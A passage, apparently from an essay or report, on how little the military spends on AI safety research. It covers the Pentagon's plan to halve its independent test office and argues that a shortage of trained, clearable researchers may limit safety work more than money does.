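The military's share of safety research funding is even harder to find. DARPA has paid for work on robustness, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to publish a total. The closest published figure is for testing. Hegseth expected to save $300 million or more each year by halving the Pentagon's independent test office, which tests all kinds of weapons and not only AI. That is nearly as much as the six research programmes received or planned to spend over several years.

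A low ratio doesn't prove that spending is too low, because computers and missiles cost far more than researchers. A shortage of qualified people may limit the work more than a shortage of money. In 2016, Yampolskiy estimated that full-time safety researchers made up 1 per cent of the field, and that only about a dozen of them had formal training in the relevant sciences. The field has grown a lot since then, but a military programme also needs people who can get a security clearance. If a government doubled its grants overnight, much of the money would probably go to researchers already working on the problem. Training new ones takes years, which is one of the better reasons to fund it before the systems are in service.
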